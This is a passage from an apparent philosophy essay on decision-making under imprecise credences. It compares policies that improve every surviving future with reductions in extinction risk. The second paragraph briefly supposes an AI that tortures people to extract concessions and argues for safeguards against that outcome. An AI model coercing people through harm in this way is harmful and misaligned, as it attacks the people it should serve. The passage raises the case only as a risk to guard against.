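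Some actions look good on most or all estimates. If a policy makes every surviving world better by 5, then at a 10 percent chance of survival it raises the range of expected values from between −2 and +4 to between −1.5 and +4.5. We still can't say whether the expected value is positive, but the policy adds 0.5 on every estimate. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, by contrast, adds 0.4 on the most optimistic estimate and subtracts 0.2 on the most pessimistic one. It helps on two thirds of the range, but treating that as a two-thirds chance of helping assumes that each estimate is equally likely, which is the kind of precise judgment that imprecise credences are meant to avoid.

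DiGiovanni would question even the policy that adds 5, since its effects in futures nobody has imagined might be bad. That worry seems fair for a detailed plan to shape the values of a civilization in the distant future. It is less convincing for precautions against an AI that tortures people to extract concessions, because we understand fairly well what makes that outcome bad and can name the safeguards that would make it less likely. Such precautions could still backfire, but someone who can't tell whether F is positive has a better reason to support them than to support survival at any cost.
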